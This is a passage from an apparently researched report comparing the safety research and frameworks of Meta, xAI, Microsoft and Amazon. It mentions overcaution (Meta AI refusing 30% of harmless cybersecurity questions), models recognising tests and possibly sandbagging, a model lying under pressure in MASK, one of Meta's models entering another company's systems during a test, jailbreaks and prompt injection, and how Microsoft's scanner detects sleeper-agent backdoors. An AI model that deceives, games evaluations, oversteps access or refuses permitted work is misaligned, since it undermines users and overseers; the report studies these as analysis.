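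Muse Spark was also the most vulnerable of the four models to prompt injection, the attack that LlamaFirewall is meant to stop. Meta ran this test without the extra protections in its products, and was still working on better defences.

The comparison of refusals probably favors Meta. Meta tested its finished product, Meta AI, with its safeguards in place. It tested the other companies' models through their developer APIs, which may lack some of the protections in their consumer products. Muse Spark may still have been the best at refusing, but the table doesn't establish that. Meta's safeguards also made its product overcautious. In its faster mode, Meta AI refused 30% of harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 11% for the model alone.

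### Outside testers and what the report omits

Apollo Research, one of Meta's outside evaluators, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined, which casts doubt on the model's good test results.

Meta found that Muse Spark's output expressed suspicion of being tested in 19.8% of cases on public benchmarks, but in only 2.0% on Meta's own tests. This awareness appeared to change the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. Meta also checked whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities and did not find enough evidence that it was. It acknowledged that behavioural tests alone could not rule out a model strategic enough to make such results look believable. Anthropic has gone further on this problem with its activation-steering experiments.

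Another outside team tried to get around the safeguards and found a handful of working jailbreaks. Meta fixed most of them before launch. Meta also used PropensityBench, a set of high-stakes scenarios. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* credits the benchmark to the university's researchers and the company Scale AI.

The report has several important omissions:

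- Meta didn't fully assess whether Muse Spark could help experts develop new biological weapons, although it thought the model might pose a similar risk there. It put this off until a future release made the assessment necessary.
- It didn't test what would happen if someone retrained the model to cause harm, because users had no access to the weights. The results therefore can't justify releasing Muse Spark as an open model.
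- It published no numerical results on how well Meta AI follows the company's ordinary content rules.
- It kept some of its safeguards against weapons misuse secret, so that people could not use the details to defeat them.

Meta can easily justify keeping its safeguards secret, but it has less excuse for leaving out the content results. Its products reach an enormous number of people, and outsiders would learn more from its failure rates than from an assurance that it met its internal standards.

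### Reports on later models

In June 2026 Meta released another safety report, for a version of Muse Spark that has several agents reason about a problem together. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gives this version the same risk ratings as the original. Meta's July report on Muse Spark 1.1 includes interviews in which staff asked the model for feedback on its training and use. Fortune (2026) noted that 1.1 was still behind the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding measure.

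These updates matter because the April report assumed that people would reach Muse Spark only through Meta's own products, and that attackers could not exploit tools connected to a user's accounts. By September, Meta was selling Muse Spark 1.3 to outside developers, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), and Wang was promoting personal agents that could work around the clock. Prompt injection is a much bigger problem for an agent that can read a person's email than for a chatbot.

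Meta delayed the highest-reasoning version of 1.3 until it had run more safety tests. Wang told Axios that safety was one of the most important topics inside the company and that Meta had "meaningfully increased" its spending on safety and alignment. He also said Meta had not yet needed to pause any work, even though one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test.

### Why Meta moved up the safety index

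Meta's own grade barely improved, and it moved up the Future of Life Institute's index partly because the companies around it did worse. Its best mark was a C- for its safety framework. The Institute praised the added detail about how catastrophes might happen and noted that Meta pays people who report flaws related to catastrophic risk, but still gave it an F for existential safety. Better documents and testing are a more likely reason for the rise than its three new papers.

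The most direct reason for the new testing is that Meta's model was more capable. Muse Spark was capable enough in biology that Meta could not rule out that it could help someone build a weapon, and Wang links more powerful models to more attention to safety. This explains the tests for loss of control less well, because Meta thought Muse Spark lacked the abilities needed to cause it, which means the company tested for that danger before its own model made it pressing.

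New legal requirements probably encouraged Meta to put more in writing. Its framework now covers any model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold California uses.

Meta recruited heavily from its competitors in 2025, but its best-known recruits came to build more capable models, so their arrival is weak evidence that Meta imported a safety culture. Wang's background is a clearer link to safety research, because he came from Scale AI, which helped create both PropensityBench and MASK. Scale AI developed MASK with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that received most of its money through Open Philanthropy.

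Other tests in the report also come from organisations that worry about catastrophe. Anthropic devised Agentic Misalignment, Google DeepMind created a test of whether models can act stealthily, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, produced BioTIER. Because anyone can use these tests, effective altruism may have influenced Meta through them, even though the movement has few known ties to the company.

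This makes Meta a partial exception to the idea that frontier-risk work depends on effective altruists inside a company. Meta now tests extensively for catastrophic risks, work that the narrow count leaves out, but it borrowed many of its most relevant tests from others. It has published far less of the original research that produces such tests than the three leading companies have, and this remains the widest gap between Meta and them.

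## xAI: a founder who warns of extinction and almost no published research

Elon Musk's concern about AI dates to a 2012 conversation in which Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, warned him about the technology, according to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors. Musk later helped found OpenAI, and in 2023 he started xAI, which he said would be a safer alternative to OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He also took on Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety as an adviser.

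Yet the Future of Life Institute counts no xAI research on extreme risks and found no sign of sustained engagement with existential safety at the company. xAI's published safety work consists mainly of frameworks and model cards.

### How the safety framework changed

xAI put out a first draft of its framework in February 2025. xAI's *2025.02.10 RMF Draft* (2025) named several tests of dangerous knowledge but gave the limits as "X%", with an example beside each. For a test of practical virology, the example was 15%. Expert virologists scored 22.1% on average in their own specialities, and the best models of the time scored 35.4%. A limit as low as 15% would have been demanding, since a model as good as the best could have met it only if safeguards blocked many of its answers. But xAI left the real limits to a later version. xAI's *2025.02.20 RMF Draft* (2025), a revision published ten days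 later, still had the placeholders.

In August xAI (2025) published a finished framework with two numerical limits, one covering dangerous questions about biology and chemistry and the other covering lying. Neither is tied to the virology test. xAI (2025) kept both limits in a December update written to comply with California's AI transparency law. The latest version (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June 2026 and contains neither limit.

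| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology and chemistry questions the model may answer | Fewer than 1 in 20 | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No number |
| How often the model may lie under pressure | Less than half the time | Less than half the time | No number |
| Condition for release | Meeting both limits | Meeting both limits | xAI finds the risks "acceptable" |
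| Main dangers | Malicious use and loss of control | The same | The same, plus harmful manipulation |
| Cyberattacks | xAI's models are less able than a human professional | The same | Leading models already give attackers "meaningful uplift" |

The August framework is strongest on biological and chemical weapons. xAI identified the steps an attacker would have to complete, such as planning, getting around controls on the supply of equipment, and growing a pathogen. Filters scan users' conversations for these narrow subjects and make Grok decline to answer. Outside experts helped xAI identify the steps, including the RAND Corporation and SecureBio, the pandemic-prevention non-profit whose test Meta uses.

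xAI's limit of one in 20 also looks stricter than Meta's example, which allows a model to handle a fifth of dangerous requests unsafely. But the companies use different questions, and xAI's are internal, so outsiders can't easily check the result. xAI did not say whether it had met this limit, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from AI Lab Watch.

In both 2025 versions of its framework, xAI said it planned to add limits tied to other tests, but it removed the existing limits instead. The June 2026 framework still mentions thresholds and "risk tiers", but outsiders can't tell from it how dangerous a model would have to be before xAI held it back.

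The June version is better in other ways. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and it has added state-sponsored hackers to the people it tries to keep from stealing its models. It also says it will develop and release a model only if its assessments find the risks acceptable. In the earlier versions, xAI gave numbers, which the June version lacks, but didn't explain how a result would affect a release.

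All three versions of xAI's framework call exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative". That is fair, because nobody knows exactly how such a disaster would happen, but Google DeepMind's researchers face the same uncertainty and wrote a long research plan in response. xAI's June framework says the company's work on loss of control centres on oversight of models, training against deception, and tests of agents in closed environments. Other companies publish research on all of these subjects, so xAI may well have findings that would interest them.

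### What the limit on lying measures

The limit on lying uses MASK, the honesty test that also appears in Meta's framework. A tester first asks the model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then asks again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. For example, a model lies if it says in the neutral setting that a drug failed its trial, then tells a customer the drug works because it was told to sell it. A mistaken belief about the trial doesn't count as a lie if the model gives the same answer both times.

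xAI allowed a model to lie in just under half of these cases. The number is generous, though Meta's example is looser still. The larger difference is that Meta combines MASK with tests of whether a model could escape supervision. In xAI's framework, MASK was the only test of loss of control with a limit attached.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A model that lies because its instructions push it to is being obedient, which is a different problem from having secret goals. A scheming model might do well on MASK, since it would have no reason to lie about a drug trial. A company could also improve its score just by telling the model to be honest. xAI does tell its models this in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

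xAI's choice to measure honesty under pressure has some merit. It fits the company's stated aim of building "maximally truth-seeking" AI, and an honest model is easier to supervise than a dishonest one. But a model's honesty is a poor basis for deciding that it won't escape human control.

The Future of Life Institute criticized the limits as "effectively non-binding". xAI described them as criteria for deployment, but the Institute found no procedure linking a failed test to a release decision, and no person or body with defined authority to make that decision. In practice, xAI could then decide for itself when the limits applied. It apparently treated an agentic coding model as outside the scope of the limit on lying, although *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the framework had no such exception.

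The Institute based its review on the August 2025 framework, although xAI had since published the December one. This makes little difference to the criticism of the limits, which were the same in both. The June 2026 version came out after the Institute had finished collecting evidence.

### Grok 4 and the model cards

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Its first model card appeared in August, along with the finished framework. Around the end of that month xAI also seems to have added instructions against misuse to its system prompt, which it later published. People had by then been using Grok 4 for more than a month. A report that arrives after release can still be useful to researchers, but it comes too late for anyone outside the company to object to the release.

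The cards have since become a regular part of xAI's releases, and they contain a little about its methods. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) explains how the company trains against bad behaviour. A language model judges how serious the behaviour is, and the training reduces the reward for that attempt. xAI applies this penalty both in situations designed to provoke a particular fault and more generally in many kinds of training.

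This method is reasonable, but it could teach a model to hide its misbehaviour, a risk that worries researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A research team would study whether this happens to Grok and publish its findings. The card also reports using a modified version of MASK, which makes its results harder to compare with those of other companies.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were unimpressed by xAI's testing. One wrote of "gaping holes", mainly the lack of any data on whether Grok can do AI research, a capability that Anthropic and Meta both test for. The reviewers also thought xAI had not tried hard enough to find out everything its models could do, which can make a dangerous model look harmless.

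xAI's frameworks offer another kind of check. Grok answers people publicly on X, Musk's social network, and xAI says it watches these exchanges and responds quickly when something goes wrong. This can catch rudeness, flattery and some falsehoods. It is much less use against someone who asks about pathogens in a private conversation, or a model that behaves well when it has an audience. xAI itself observes that people mostly use AI in private, which limits how much outsiders can report.

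### Devin Kim's allegations

The most detailed account of safety work inside xAI comes from Devin Kim, a former engineer who joined the company in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. In June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX in California for retaliation and wrongful discharge. He alleges that he complained repeatedly about xAI's failure to prioritise safety. He says his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present on the subject to company leaders.

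According to the lawsuit, as Claims Journal reports it, Musk expected xAI to carry out proper safety testing, but Ba ignored his directions and rejected Kim's proposed safeguards. These claims remain unproven. Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded to requests for comment. Weeks before the alleged firing, xAI had said in its August framework that it would let employees report breaches anonymously and protect them from retaliation.

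In October Kim repeated some of his claims to the New York City Council. He testified that only three of xAI's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. He also said the company had pressed him to bypass safety features, and that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reports Kim's claim that his boss had called AI safety useless and said AI would kill everyone anyway.

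xAI had been reluctant to appear. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to testify under oath at a hearing on 5 October, while the council had to subpoena xAI, as Stan (2026), in *These firms owe it to the public*, reported beforehand. The company missed that hearing and testified on 16 October after the council threatened further legal action. It sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of government affairs, who said under oath that she knew nothing of Kim's dismissal or his allegations. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters that she thought Castillo Madrid was lying. That is Menin's opinion, and a manager in government affairs might not know the details of an engineer's dismissal. Still, Kim's lawsuit had been in the news for four months.

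xAI has not publicly answered the substance of what Kim says. According to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions,’ De La Rosa on SpaceXAI* (2026), Menin told Castillo Madrid that Grok had produced a sexualised image of Menin within seconds, despite the "strict controls" xAI says it has. Castillo Madrid replied that her safety team could look into it. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee, concluded that AI companies in general cannot regulate themselves.

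Kim's account warrants some caution. He is seeking damages, and he sued days before SpaceX's planned stock-market listing, when bad publicity could do the most harm. Shortly before suing, he also became president of the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's organisation. But his figure of three people is close to Mentat's estimate of two or three safety staff, and it fits the Future of Life Institute's failure to find a meaningful team. These sources may not be fully independent, but xAI could easily refute them by publishing the size of its team.

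### Under SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Quartz. The business is now called SpaceXAI. Musk already controlled both companies, so the purchase did not bring in an owner with different views. xAI had given up its status as a public-benefit corporation, the legal form that Anthropic uses, by May 2024, so any protection that status offered was gone well before the purchase.

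Many senior people left around the time of the sale. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported that half of the founding team had left by 11 February. Musk had started the company with eleven researchers, several from Google DeepMind. Such turnover would make it harder to build any research group, but it can't explain why xAI had published nothing on extreme risks in the previous three years.

xAI has made some progress since the sale. Besides releasing the April model card and the longer framework, it planned to give the government early access to its models, as did Microsoft and Google, according to a May headline carried by Claims Journal. The new framework takes much of its vocabulary from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, just as the December version followed California's law. Regulation seems to be an important reason xAI writes these documents. The laws require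 risk assessments, which xAI now describes at length, but not original research.

### Staff, time, money or priorities

A shortage of money is the easiest explanation to rule out, because a company worth $250 billion could comfortably afford a dozen researchers. Much useful safety research needs only modest computing power, and xAI has plenty.

xAI's late start also explains a little of its lack of published research. It had to catch up with established competitors, which may have left little room for research with no immediate use. But Anthropic, which started in 2021, published its work on Constitutional AI the following year, while xAI was more than three years old when the Future of Life Institute finished its count. Anthropic's founders had already done safety research at OpenAI, which suggests that the people a company starts with matter more than its age.

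Staff numbers offer a better explanation. If Kim's figures are right, three of xAI's 200 technical employees, or 1.5%, worked on safety training. Olson estimated that safety specialists made up 3.4% of all employees, technical or not, at xAI and its three larger competitors combined. Even at that rate, a technical staff of 200 would include only about seven. Part of the gap between xAI and its larger competitors therefore comes from its size. Three people working on Grok's training would also have had little time to write papers.

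Still, xAI's lack of safety staff probably follows from its priorities, since a company decides whom to hire. xAI had a famous founder who said he feared catastrophe, an adviser who knew the field well, and the money to recruit, yet neither the Institute nor Kim describes a group of researchers whose job was to study how AI might escape control. A poor reputation may since have made hiring harder, because a safety researcher with other offers has little reason to join a company that seems not to value the work.

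It is less clear whose priorities were to blame. In Kim's account, Musk wanted safety testing and a manager blocked it. If that is true, a founder's concern can fail to reach the people who assign the work. But Musk ran the company and could have overruled Ba or hired someone who could. Kim's account may also be too favorable to Musk, because Kim may not have known all of Musk's instructions. A simpler possibility is that Musk wanted safety but wanted to catch up with OpenAI more.

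The remark that Kim attributes to his boss suggests another way that concern about AI can fail to produce safety research. Someone who believes that AI will kill everyone may conclude that such research is pointless. Someone else with the same fear may decide that the best protection is to build the most powerful AI before less trustworthy people do. Musk's description of xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI is close to this second view. Neither belief requires a company to publish any research.

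Google DeepMind's leaders have similar sympathies, but the company also has experienced researchers who want to work on extreme risks and managers who give them the time. A committed group like that can explain the gap between the two companies, although the comparison doesn't show that its members need to be effective altruists.

xAI's trouble with ordinary product safety also limits what it can show about the movement. In the months before Kim sued, people's widespread use of Grok to undress others in photographs caused a global uproar, as Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) recounts. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers cited reports that the victims included children. If xAI lacked only effective altruists, one would expect it to neglect research on catastrophe but to guard against this kind of harm about as well as other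 companies do. Preventing such images takes no special belief about extinction, and Meta was giving away filters for harmful content in 2023. xAI seems to have given low priority to safety of every kind, so its lack of papers is weaker evidence for the importance of effective altruism than it first appears.

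## Microsoft: much security research, little on loss of control

Microsoft is the strongest challenge to the claim that companies with few known ties to effective altruism publish little safety research. If safety research is defined broadly, Microsoft may publish as much of it as Anthropic, and one Microsoft project closed a gap in defences against biological weapons. But most of Microsoft's research is about people attacking or misusing AI, and very little is about developers losing control of it.

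### Who does the work

Microsoft Research publishes on most of computer science. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a newer laboratory, AI Frontiers, which works on making models safer, more capable and more efficient. The AI Red Team attacks the company's own products to find faults before criminals do.

The Office of Responsible AI helps define which kinds of content and behaviour count as harmful. It is part of a wider programme that checks products before release. In the year to June 2026, this programme reviewed nearly 2,500 generative-AI products and features, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. It also reviewed more than 450 "sensitive uses", over 30% of which involved AI agents.

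Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI business, announced the newest group, the superintelligence team, in November 2025. As part of its partnership with OpenAI, Microsoft had earlier agreed not to pursue artificial general intelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025). Suleyman said the team would put human control ahead of maximum capability. He said that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission" in Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025).

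Suleyman talks about the danger much as the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. Musk's warnings led to almost no research at xAI, which is a reason not to read too much into Suleyman's. By August 2026 Ali Farhadi was leading the team, and Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft 2.5* that its long-term mission was to make Microsoft self-sufficient in AI.

### What the red team learned from 100 products

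The red team began in 2018, mainly looking for traditional security flaws. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. The team carried out more than 100 in 2025 alone.

The team starts from a harm that a product could cause and works backwards to how it might happen. For each case it records who might cause the harm, which weakness makes it possible and what the result would be. The person responsible need not be an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when a chatbot accidentally produces harmful content for an ordinary user than when someone tricks it into producing the same content.

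Their main finding is that simple attacks on AI products often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. A product also contains databases, filters and older software, and an attacker can combine weaknesses in several of them, which a test of the model alone would miss. In one case, the fault was in an outdated video-processing component unrelated to the AI.

The paper's four other case studies cover a model that accepted dangerous requests in images but refused them in text, the use of a model to automate scams, a chatbot's replies to a person in distress, and gender stereotypes in generated pictures. The team also tested Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 models in four languages. Microsoft had done the later stages of training, including safety training, only in English, but the models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

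These lessons are useful to anyone who sells AI products, and they draw on experience few other organisations have. But they are the team's own account of its work, and the paper doesn't give failure rates that would let outsiders compare Microsoft's products with other companies'. None of the case studies concerns a model that pursues its own goals. Bullwinkel and colleagues list how to test for deception and self-replication among their open questions.

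### A weakness in the screening of DNA orders

Laboratories order custom DNA from manufacturers, which use software to check that an order won't produce a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. Most of this software compares the order with known dangerous sequences. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI tools for designing proteins could be used to evade this software. Such a tool might rewrite a harmful protein so that it kept its shape, and perhaps its effect, but its sequence no longer resembled any known dangerous one.

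Horvitz, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and their team tested this by generating about 76,000 digital designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. Nobody made the redesigned proteins, so it was unclear whether they would still do harm.

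The researchers then treated the problem like a newly discovered software flaw, telling only the people who could fix it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* lists two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, among the partners, along with developers of screening software. Over ten months the group developed a patch and distributed it to manufacturers around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The results appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The patched software still missed about 3% of the redesigned proteins.

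Later research has been fairly reassuring. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) reported laboratory tests on harmless proteins and concluded that design tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and escaped detection. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested four patched programs on a harder task, in which they received only short pieces of each sequence. Two performed well without changes, and the other two did better after upgrades.

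Wittmann and colleagues don't expect this to last. If design tools improve enough, comparing sequences will stop working, and screeners will need software that predicts what a protein does. Several groups have begun to develop such software, but none of it is ready for use.

This is some of the most practical frontier-risk work that any of the seven companies has published, because the researchers found a weakness and then repaired it. Microsoft had little to gain commercially, since the faulty software belonged to others. The project began because one senior scientist was worried and had the standing to act.

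### Looking for hidden behaviour in a model

Someone who tampers with a model's training can plant a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Anthropic showed that ordinary safety training can fail to remove such behaviour, and researchers call these backdoored models sleeper agents. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for finding them. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of the red team co-wrote the accompanying paper, which the Berkman Klein Center's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) summarises.

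The scanner relies on three signs of tampering. A tampered model's attention treats the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes unusually predictable. The model also tends to memorise the examples that taught it the hidden behaviour, and sometimes repeats parts of them. An incomplete version of the trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

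The scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text. It then picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly the model shows the three signs in response. It requires no further training of the model and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models that had been tampered with to give a fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the hidden behaviour was more varied, such as writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, or weights, while Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion, although it uses only 80 billion at a time. The scanner also needs access to the weights, so customers can't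 use it on a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

Microsoft treats hidden behaviour as something an attacker put there. Alignment researchers also worry that a model could acquire a hidden goal during normal training, and the scanner would probably be much less useful against that. The model would have no planted examples to repeat, and its behaviour might depend on a general situation, such as believing that nobody is watching, instead of a phrase.

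*Compositional Threat Analysis* also discusses a method that may carry over better. It uses a model's internal activity to detect when the model is about to misbehave, without looking for the trigger. In controlled tests on sleeper agents, it separated good behaviour from bad almost perfectly.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft is one of twelve AI developers that have published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, covered three capabilities: advanced autonomy, cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. The 2026 version added loss of control and harmful manipulation.

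Microsoft first tests a model's general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If the model does well enough, testers assess it more deeply, trying to bring out everything it can do, for example by giving it tools or extra training. They then rate each capability low, medium, high or critical. The table gives the 2026 thresholds for the top two levels.

| Capability | High | Critical |
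|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Meaningful help to an expert with a new threat, or to a moderately skilled person with a known one | Meaningful help to an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or much lower barriers for an unskilled person |
| Cyberattacks | Meaningful help to people of low to medium skill with highly destructive attacks | The same for unskilled people with major vulnerabilities, or new ways for experts to attack well-defended targets |
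| Advanced autonomy | Several days' worth of general work, or most coding at expert level | Full automation of AI research at a fraction of the human cost |
| Loss of control | None set | None set |
| Harmful manipulation | None set | None set |

Microsoft may release a model rated high or critical only after safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision after receiving a written case that the safeguards are adequate and the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The board and internal auditors have general oversight. Terms such as "meaningful" leave the executives a lot of room for judgement. Microsoft defends these qualitative thresholds by saying that the science of testing is still immature.

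Microsoft also promises in the framework that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until it can. The promise is unusually firm and doesn't depend on what competitors do. Microsoft kept it in the framework in February 2026, the same month that Anthropic dropped its own. On paper, Microsoft now has a stricter rule about pausing than Anthropic, even though it has hardly any known ties to effective altruism and Anthropic has the most. But Microsoft has had less reason to regret the promise, because it was not yet competing at the frontier with its own models. Its testers may also consider how much a model adds to the tools already available, including open models, so other developers' releases can still affect the model's risk rating.

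The changes in 2026 follow the law closely, and Microsoft's list of revisions cites the European Union's code of practice and the laws of California and New York. The company used to test any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and any others it expected to be at the frontier. It now tests models covered by the relevant laws. It also used to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months, but now does so only when a model's risks change materially.

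For loss of control, Microsoft says only that it is researching how to test models and how much risk to accept. Two months later, Meta had numerical limits for some related behaviour, though they were lenient. Microsoft's 2025 framework mentioned automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought as a possible safeguard. The 2026 version omits this, despite OpenAI's encouraging results with such monitoring.

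### Microsoft's own models and OpenAI's tests

For several years Microsoft's most important AI products ran on OpenAI's models, and the two companies shared responsibility for checking them. Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft as saying in October 2023 that the companies had together set capability thresholds that would trigger a review before release. A joint Deployment Safety Board carried out the reviews. Microsoft had some say over the models, but it isn't clear how much of the testing it did itself.

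The framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops. It also covers another company's model if Microsoft retrains it substantially, generally using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If Microsoft sells an OpenAI model or builds it into its Copilot assistant without such retraining, the model gets the checks that apply to all Microsoft's AI products. To assess such a model for dangerous capabilities, Microsoft presumably relies heavily on the tests OpenAI runs under its own framework.

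This arrangement helps explain why Microsoft has published so little on loss of control. A company has less reason to study the dangers of artificial general intelligence if it has agreed not to build it and its partner employs people to study them. That reason is weakening as Microsoft develops its own models. It launched seven in June 2026, and Suleyman (2026) said in *Building a hill-climbing machine* that it was also building a "superintelligence lab". In October he told staff that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and had needed a quarter of the computing to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report.

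It is hard to tell which of these models Microsoft has assessed under the framework. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, for a reasoning model, gives no risk level for any of the five capabilities. Under several headings, including the acceptable-use policy, it states that "the provider has not supplied this information", although Microsoft is the provider. The card refers readers to a technical paper for the safety and alignment tests, so the missing ratings don't prove Microsoft skipped the assessment. The model is also only medium-sized and may not have needed the deeper tests.

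MAI-Base-2 will be a better test of the framework. Microsoft has finished the first stage of the model's training, and its rules call for initial tests during and after that stage. The company also promises to publish information about a model's risk classification.

### Which papers a narrow count would include

The table shows whether nine pieces of Microsoft's recent work are relevant to extreme risks, the test used for the narrow count. Four come from the 2026 transparency report. TaskTracker detects prompt injection, and RAMPART repeatedly checks whether a system still meets its safety and security claims. ASSERT turns a customer's written rules for an agent into tests, and PazaBench ranks speech-recognition systems in 39 African languages.

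| Work | Main subject | In a narrow count? |
|---|---|---|
| DNA-screening study, 2025 | Frontier risk | Yes: biological misuse |
| Screening of short sequences, 2026 | Frontier risk | Yes: biological misuse |
| Laboratory test of redesigned proteins, 2025 | Frontier risk | Perhaps: a collaboration with a US government institute |
| Backdoor scanner, 2026 | Security | Probably: helps find deliberately misbehaving models |
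| Red-team lessons, 2025 | Security and harmful content | Probably not: mostly everyday product harms |
| TaskTracker | Security | Probably not: defends against outside attackers |
| RAMPART | Security | No: a general testing tool |
| ASSERT | Reliability | No: checks whether agents follow customers' rules |
| PazaBench | Reliability | No: measures the quality of speech recognition |

Three or four of the nine works would probably qualify. Microsoft chose to publicise all nine, so the proportion is a poor guide to its research as a whole. Still, the narrow count includes only four Meta papers from the start of 2025 to the end of May 2026. Microsoft published two or three of the qualifying works in the same period, and it may have published others. AI Lab Watch gave Microsoft a low research score in July 2025, before the *Science* study and the scanner came out. Microsoft's output on extreme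 risks may therefore be close to Meta's, though there is no sign that it approaches Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's.

### Should security research count as safety research?

Many of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe involve failures of ordinary computer security. A thief who copies a dangerous model can remove its safeguards, and an attacker who takes over an agent can make it do harm however well its developers trained it. Defenders can also limit the damage without knowing why a model is misbehaving. Microsoft's newer controls give each agent an identity that others can verify, restrict which tools it may use, require approval for actions that are hard to undo, and let administrators block its access. These controls would hinder a model with bad goals of its own as well as one that an outsider has hijacked.

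Google DeepMind's plan for advanced AI relies on the same idea when it treats the model as an employee who may be working against the company. If that counts as safety research, similar work at Microsoft should count too, even though its staff call it security.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also think it is unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to "solve" AI safety. They would rather make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. Computer security has made progress this way for decades without producing a perfectly secure system.

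This works against criminals, who usually give up when an attack costs more than it earns, but less well against a misaligned model, which is already inside the system and may lose nothing by trying again. Limits on access also become harder to maintain as companies give agents more freedom to do useful work. Security research also doesn't cover how to give a model the right goals, or how to tell whether it has them. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only until they end could pass every red-team exercise.

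Microsoft's own documents support this objection. In January 2025 its red team didn't know how best to test for deception, and more than a year later its framework still had no threshold for loss of control. The superintelligence team may eventually fill the gap, and by September 2026 it had begun a public consultation on a code of conduct for Microsoft's models. But finding out whether a very capable model follows such a code is harder than writing one.

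One way to decide whether research addresses misalignment is to ask whether it would still help if there were no human attacker. The controls on agents would, and so would DNA screening, which checks an order no matter who or what designed the sequence. TaskTracker wouldn't, because it looks for instructions planted by an outsider, and the backdoor scanner probably wouldn't help much either. By this standard, Microsoft has done more relevant work than its number of alignment papers suggests, but it still has very little research on why models develop bad goals or how to detect them.

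Commercial interest is enough to explain most of Microsoft's security research, without any influence from effective altruism. Microsoft sells security products, and the businesses that buy its other software want protection from hackers. The DNA project is harder to explain commercially, and it is the best evidence from Microsoft that serious work on catastrophic misuse can begin at a company with few known ties to effective altruism.

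## Amazon: safety work that most trackers leave out

According to Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, Amazon has mainly been valuable to the AI industry as a data-centre host for companies such as Anthropic for most of the time since ChatGPT appeared. But Amazon also builds its own models, including a family called Nova, and has published detailed tests of two of them. The tests mostly look at whether a model could help someone do great harm. Amazon has published much less on whether a model might escape human control.

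### One threshold for each danger

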